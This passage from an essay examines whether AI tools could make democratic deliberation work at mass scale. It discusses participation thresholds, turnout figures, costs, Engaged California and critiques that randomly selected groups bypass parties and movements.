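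AI could help spread the rarer ideas. Landemore suggests it could detect when conversations start to repeat themselves, and take promising ideas from one assembly to another. She warns that it might spread prejudice just as easily, and proposes an ethics committee to check what it passes on. Whoever ran the software would have great influence over what millions of people discussed. The assemblies would also no longer be independent of each other, so their agreement would be weaker evidence of what the public thinks.

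### Would 10 to 15 percent be enough?

As a fallback, Landemore suggests that deliberation might count as "mass" if 10 to 15 percent of the population took part in rotating assemblies. She compares this with referendums, which people generally consider legitimate if at least half the electorate votes. She thinks the threshold for deliberation can be well below half, because deliberation demands more of people than voting does and random selection would keep the participants representative. It would still be higher than the 1.5 percent France achieved. She admits the exact figure is somewhat arbitrary.

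The table shows what different thresholds would require in France. The last column assumes that 22 percent of the people invited would come, as in Neblo and colleagues' experiment with members of Congress.

| Share taking part | People | Assemblies of 100 | Share of the population to invite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 1 million | 10,000 | 7% |
| 10% | 6.7 million | 67,000 | 45% |
| 15% | 10 million | 100,000 | 68% |
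| 50% | 33.5 million | 335,000 | More than everyone |

About 13 percent of the people invited to Meta's weekend forum on chatbots came. At that rate, organisers would have to invite 77 percent of the population to get 10 percent to come, and they could not reach 15 percent even by inviting everyone. Landemore recognises the problem and prefers compulsory participation or strong incentives.

A random sample of 1,000 people is already fairly accurate, so accuracy cannot justify such large numbers. A better argument is that participants could pass on what they learned. If a random 10 percent of the population took part, someone who regularly talks to 20 people would have an 88 percent chance of talking to at least one participant, compared with 26 percent if 1.5 percent took part. At the higher rate, many more non-participants could ask someone they trusted why opinions had changed, instead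 of relying on a published report.

Even so, 85 to 90 percent of people would not have deliberated. That falls short of mass participation as Fishkin defines it, and Lafont's objection would still apply to everyone outside the assemblies. Organisers could reduce the problem by choosing a different tenth of the population each year, so that everyone took part within ten years, much as Athenians took turns on their Council. But each person would still have to accept other people's conclusions on the issues discussed in the other nine years.

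Ten percent of a chatbot's billion users would be 100 million people in a million assemblies. That is more than 3,000 times as many people as Stanford's platform served in its first eight years.

### When each extra participant costs little

Enríquez and colleagues say software could replace staff in three tasks. A chatbot can prompt people to reflect on a contentious issue, a language model can summarise thousands of contributions, and an automated moderator can keep discussions civil and share out speaking time. They add that the cost of running AI models at a given level of quality has fallen roughly tenfold a year, which further reduces the cost of each extra participant.

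This is a strong argument about what organisers spend, but it leaves out the largest cost. In the Deliberation Day example, replacing every moderator with free software would save $3.1 billion but leave $18.75 billion in payments to participants. People might accept less if they could take part from home, but they would still have to give up their time.

The argument also applies best to tasks that people do alone. In March 2025, Enríquez's team began holding online and in-person deliberations in Washington, D.C., about AI in education. According to the Stanford Daily's *HAI's Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* (2025), users of the software, deliberation.io, first think about the topic alone, then answer questions from an AI agent that prompts them to reflect, and can see how other users' opinions are distributed. Like Polis, the platform does not allow direct replies,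 which makes it easier to add participants but leaves out part of what Fishkin means by deliberation.

Enríquez and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence so far comes from carefully designed settings and does not show that these tools work reliably elsewhere. They consider in-person discussion the best form of deliberation, but support using AI because they think it can reach people who would otherwise not deliberate.

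### Engaged California

California's state government has started Engaged California, a programme that uses AI to analyse what residents write. Its first topic was how to rebuild after the Los Angeles fires of 2025. Weinberg (2026) argues in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that only AI could sort contributions on such a complex subject at that scale.

Easy sorting is not enough to make a consultation mass deliberation, which also depends on how many people the state invited, how many took part, how closely they resembled the people affected, and whether they responded to each other's reasons. Even deciding who was affected is difficult. A tenant who lost her home and left the state has a strong claim to be heard, but a random sample of Californians would exclude her. Fire victims also have an unusually strong motive to take part, so high turnout among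 them would not mean that people would turn out to discuss chatbots.

Weinberg expects AI to support dialogue among tens of thousands of people instead of dozens. In a state of about 39 million people, 50,000 participants would be 0.13 percent of the population, less than a tenth of the share that took part in France.

Smaller places can involve a larger share of their residents. Fort Collins, Colorado, used AI to analyse more than 4,000 long written responses about a land-use dispute. If each came from a different resident, about 2.4 percent of the city's 170,000 people responded. AI made it practical for the city to consider every response, but residents who write to their city are not necessarily deliberating with each other.

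Weinberg thinks the remaining obstacles are political and bureaucratic. Public bodies often lack staff who can choose the software, check its summaries and hold suppliers to account. Someone has to check, for example, that a small group's specific complaint has not been lost under a general heading. These tasks add staff costs that are easy to overlook when arguing that participants are cheap to add.

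### Why would people come?

Cheaper moderation does not give people a reason to spend a weekend discussing AI. Gelauff and colleagues expect that getting people to attend will remain difficult even if software solves the problems of venues and staff. They also note that people may accept an online invitation more readily but then fail to turn up, because they have committed less.

In Finland, 671 of the 30,000 people in the original sample took part, or 2.2 percent. More may have been willing, since the organisers did not need everyone, but a country that wanted most adults to take part would need a far higher rate. People's reluctance to join deliberations run with AI could make that rate harder to reach.

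An article on democracy.community argues that small groups overcome rational ignorance because each person has one voice in ten instead of one in millions. This explains why people might prepare and listen carefully once they have agreed to come, since the others will notice what they say and may change their minds. It is a weaker reason to come in the first place, because ten people still have only ten votes in the national result.

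Organisers can also make it easier to take part by spreading online sessions over several evenings, so that nobody has to travel or arrange overnight childcare. This should help carers and people with health problems, though it may exclude people who have no quiet room or are not comfortable with technology.

Governments could go further and make participation a duty, as many do with jury service. But that would take a weekend from every adult, while jury service needs only a small share of adults each year. People might also take part willingly if they expected the result to change something.

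### Do small groups bypass parties, unions and movements?

In *The Algorithmic Hand*, Peixoto (2025) argues that deliberation changes little without organised power behind it. Like Lafont, he cites background checks for gun buyers, a popular policy that remains stalled. He thinks it is stalled because representatives respond more to wealthy interests than to majorities, and that better discussion would not change this. He says serving on a randomly selected panel about segregation would have been the worst use of Rosa Parks's time. She achieved more by refusing to comply and helping to start a movement.

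Automated small groups are especially open to this criticism. Parties, unions and movements keep their members in touch, raise money, and can threaten to strike or withdraw their votes. Members of a random group meet strangers for only a few hours. Stanford's platform does not ask them to agree on anything, so they leave without a shared demand. A government could therefore consult millions of people this way and bypass the organisations able to oppose it.

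The Great National Debate partly supports the critics. Macron began it in response to mass protests, so organised pressure created the opportunity for deliberation. The people who started the protests had little part in the official debate, and some of its opponents organised a rival "True Debate" that attracted about 45,000 participants.

Peixoto argues that the more people take part, the more a government risks by ignoring them. But he does not want to abandon deliberation. Movements also need to deliberate. The civil rights organiser Ella Baker, for example, held many community meetings where people worked out what they wanted and how to get it.

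Peixoto therefore proposes using AI to help existing movements act on the conclusions of large deliberations. It might identify when a legislator is most open to pressure, or find groups that share a goal but have never worked together. None of these tools exists at scale, and he accepts that richer opponents could build them first. He also worries that people who simply follow an algorithm's instructions would not develop the skills and trust that movements depend on.

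Defenders of random selection can add that organisations leave people out too, since even protest is more common among the advantaged. A group chosen by lot can include people who belong to no party or union, and its members can question what organised groups claim on their behalf. This is a good reason to have both organisations and randomly chosen groups, but it gives the randomly chosen groups no power of their own.

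In a 2025 paper for DemocracyNext, McKinney and Chwalisz argue that the number of participants is only one kind of scale. Deliberation can also grow by spreading to more institutions, reaching higher levels of government, improving in quality or gaining more influence over decisions. An AI company might give the public more power by promising to act on the conclusions of 500 people than by inviting five million to a discussion it could ignore. The other users would still have no part in the deliberation, but the 500 would have a better reason to attend.
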